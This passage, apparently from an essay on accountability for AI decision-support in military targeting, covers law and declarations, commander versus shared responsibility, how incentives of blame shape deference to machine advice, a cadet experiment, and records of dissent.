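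Some senators want to write the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting on 10 June. It would require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would extend the standard from weapons to planning advice. The bill does not explain what such judgment involves, so an officer who approves a machine's plan after ten seconds could claim to have exercised it.

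International texts have similar limits. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, covers military AI in general. It asks states to train the people who use or approve AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. It is not legally binding, and neither are the texts from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026. The United States and China did not join the A Coruña declaration.

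By 2025, a UN expert group working on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons had replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). The new wording allows different amounts of control in different situations. But the group's subject is weapons, so agreement on this wording would not settle how much judgement a commander must exercise over a list of targets that software recommends.

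### Should the commander answer for everything?

The simplest view is that the commander alone is responsible, whichever adviser they followed. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. The best argument for this view is that it gives the person with the power to stop an attack a strong reason to check it first. If commanders could blame the software, they would have less reason to ask, for example, how it had performed under cloud cover. Another argument is that soldiers and civilians would know whom to hold to account.

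The main objection is that a commander can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for every error in it. Suppose a machine that classifies convoys as military or civilian is right 80 per cent of the time on average but only 50 per cent of the time under cloud, and the commander's screen shows only the average. On a cloudy day, the machine classifies a convoy as military, and an officer who is right 70 per cent of the time judges it civilian. If both kinds of convoy are equally common, the displayed accuracy gives a 63 per cent chance that the convoy is military, but the real chance is 30 per cent. A commander who attacks whenever the calculated chance is above 50 per cent would order the strike, despite having done the calculation correctly.

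The commander should have asked about cloud if there was time. But someone else chose to display only the average, and someone approved that choice. Punishing only the commander would leave the same display in use at every other headquarters.

Criminal law does not make commanders liable for every mistake. Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attacking civilians is a grave breach only if the attacker acts wilfully. Article 86 makes superiors liable in some circumstances for subordinates' crimes that they knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent. Software cannot commit a crime, so a commander's liability depends on the commander's own decision to use and follow it.

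### Sharing responsibility

Another view is that responsibility extends to those who built, tested, approved and installed the system. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, discuss AI advice on whether to go to war, a more political decision than most commanders face. They distinguish developers, users, and the integrators who fit the software into an existing organisation. When something goes wrong, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

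Müller and colleagues give Japanese cryptography in the Second World War as an example of failed integration. Japanese forces reused codewords for places, which helped American codebreakers work out in 1942 that Japan planned to attack Midway. The next year, the Americans decoded a Japanese message containing Admiral Yamamoto's flight details and shot down his aircraft. Müller and colleagues argue that the mathematics behind most cryptography is very robust, and that most weaknesses arise from how people use it. Better training and rules could have reduced the damage, although Yamamoto's staff were also partly responsible for what they transmitted.

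A targeting system could have the same kind of fault. The vehicle classifier may work well and the officer may read its label correctly, but the database behind it may not have been updated for years. The developer and the commander might each reasonably assume that the other had dealt with this. An integrator is best placed to notice the problem.

Critics of shared responsibility worry that if ten people are responsible for preventing an error, each will expect the other nine to do it. An army can reduce this risk by giving each person responsibility for a particular decision. A developer is responsible for reporting test results accurately, an integrator for showing the date of each record, an approving official for deciding where officers may use the system, and a commander for deciding to attack. One person's responsibility does not reduce another's, so a commander who ignored children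 playing outside the building is still responsible for attacking, even if the integrator hid the date of a record.

The law only partly provides for this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Müller and colleagues argue that systems that advise on decisions about war should go through the same review, but note that the review could not conclusively predict how an AI system would behave.

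### Could nobody be responsible?

Some philosophers argue that AI creates a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs but it would be unfair to blame anyone. For example, civilians might die because of an error in a machine's advice, even though the commander and developers were careful. The commander had no way to detect the error, the developers could not foresee what the system would learn, and the machine cannot understand punishment.

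This argument is weaker for decision support than for weapons that choose their own targets, because a person still decides whether to attack. Investigators can ask who set the pace if that person had no time to examine the advice, and why someone approved the system for decisions about life and death if nobody could explain its errors. Many apparent gaps in responsibility will turn out to be missing information about who knew what, as has been the case with the Minab strike so far.

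But in some cases everybody will have acted reasonably. This happened before AI too, for instance when an aircraft's identification equipment failed without warning. The state can still owe compensation, because Article 91 makes it responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and compensation for a breach does not depend on convicting an individual. The greater danger is that an officer must approve hundreds of targets but has no realistic way to refuse any. That officer would be formally responsible, while the people who could have changed the system escaped scrutiny.

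### How blame affects the decision

Commanders may follow the adviser that is safest for their careers instead of the one most likely to be right. Suppose the commander thinks there is a probability q that the machine is right. Let W be the punishment for following wrong advice and V the punishment for overruling right advice. The rule has the same form as the threshold for attacking, with punishments in place of the costs of the two errors. A commander who cares only about punishment will follow the machine when:

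q > W / (W + V)

If the punishment for following the machine's wrong advice equals the punishment for overruling its right advice, the commander follows the machine whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If overruling right advice brings three times the punishment, the commander follows the machine whenever it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being right. In the case where two officers contradict a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, the machine has a 42 per cent chance of being right. A commander worried about this unequal punishment would follow the machine and be wrong in 58 out of 100 such cases, instead of the 42 that would result from following the officers.

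After a scandal about a machine's mistake, the incentives might reverse. If commanders are punished three times as severely for wrongly following the machine as for wrongly overruling it, the threshold for following it rises to 75 per cent. Suppose two officers contradict a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreement lowers its chance of being right in this case to 62 per cent. The commander would overrule it, and would be wrong in 62 out of 100 such cases instead of 38.

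Officers who give advice face the same incentives. An officer who expects trouble for contradicting the machine may change a first judgment to match it. This can happen even if the procedure hides the machine's answer until the officer has given that judgment, because an experienced officer can often guess the answer. The commander then hears two matching opinions that provide little more evidence than one.

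Some people may defer to machines even when they don't fear punishment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which following a machine protects people from guilt because they can share responsibility with it. But in their experiment, they found no sign that cadets relied on the machine.

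Eighty-one officer cadets in Australia played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 short videos, a stranger appeared, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a camera or phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some videos had labels that looked like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on how often cadets decided correctly.

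In the clearer of the two sets of videos, the published estimates imply that the cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a camera. So they shot at most of the people with cameras, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce these errors.

The experimenters had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore all the labels. With 81 participants, the estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The experiment did not vary who would take the blame, so it cannot show how commanders respond to punishment. The results still suggest that a correct warning on a screen may not be enough to prevent an unlawful shot.

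An armed force can reduce these distortions by judging decisions on the information available at the time, as the law already requires. A commander who overruled a machine that had a 42 per cent chance of being right made the better choice, even if the machine proved right. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of decisions, including those that turned out well. If they look only at disasters, officers will learn which choices attract investigators, and careless decisions that happened to work will go unnoticed.

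### Keeping a record of dissent

None of this is possible if the only record is the commander's order. A useful record for the convoy might look like this:

| Time | Person or machine | Judgment | Confidence | Basis | Had seen other answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:04 | First officer | Civilian | 70% | Drone video | No |
| 21:04 | Machine | Military | 80% | Same video | No |
| 21:06 | Second officer | Civilian | 70% | Same video | No |
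| 21:08 | Commander | Civilian, hold fire | 84% | All three answers; machine unreliable under cloud | Yes |

The last column shows whether the officers answered before they saw the machine's label, and the times show how quickly the commander decided. Over many cases, reviewers can use the separate answers to measure how often the advisers make the same mistakes, and the confidence figures to check calibration. In this case, the record would also show a fault in the software, which reported 80 per cent confidence in weather where it was right only half the time.

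The commander's reason for following one adviser over another matters because it may contain information that the machine lacked. If the commander doubted the software because of cloud, reviewers can check weather records to see whether there was cloud, and test results to see whether cloud affected the software. They cannot check an entry such as "commander's judgment". Reviewers also need the software version, the date of the underlying data and a copy of what was on the screen, because the advice may be impossible to reproduce after an update. They also need to know which warnings the software displayed, which of those the commander opened, and which were in the database but never displayed.

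The directive's auditing principle covers methods, data sources and design documents. An army could follow it and still have no record that an analyst had objected to a target.

Rules for recording decisions can encourage commanders to defer to the machine. If a commander must write an explanation to overrule the machine but can accept its advice with one click, accepting is quicker and leaves less for investigators to criticise. The commander should therefore also have to give a reason for following the machine against an officer's advice, though one sentence is enough in either case.

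When there is no time to write, the system can record the advice automatically and the commander can state the reason for the decision aloud. If the commander adds a reason afterwards, the record should show when it was added, because someone who already knows how the decision turned out may sincerely remember having had a better reason than the real one.
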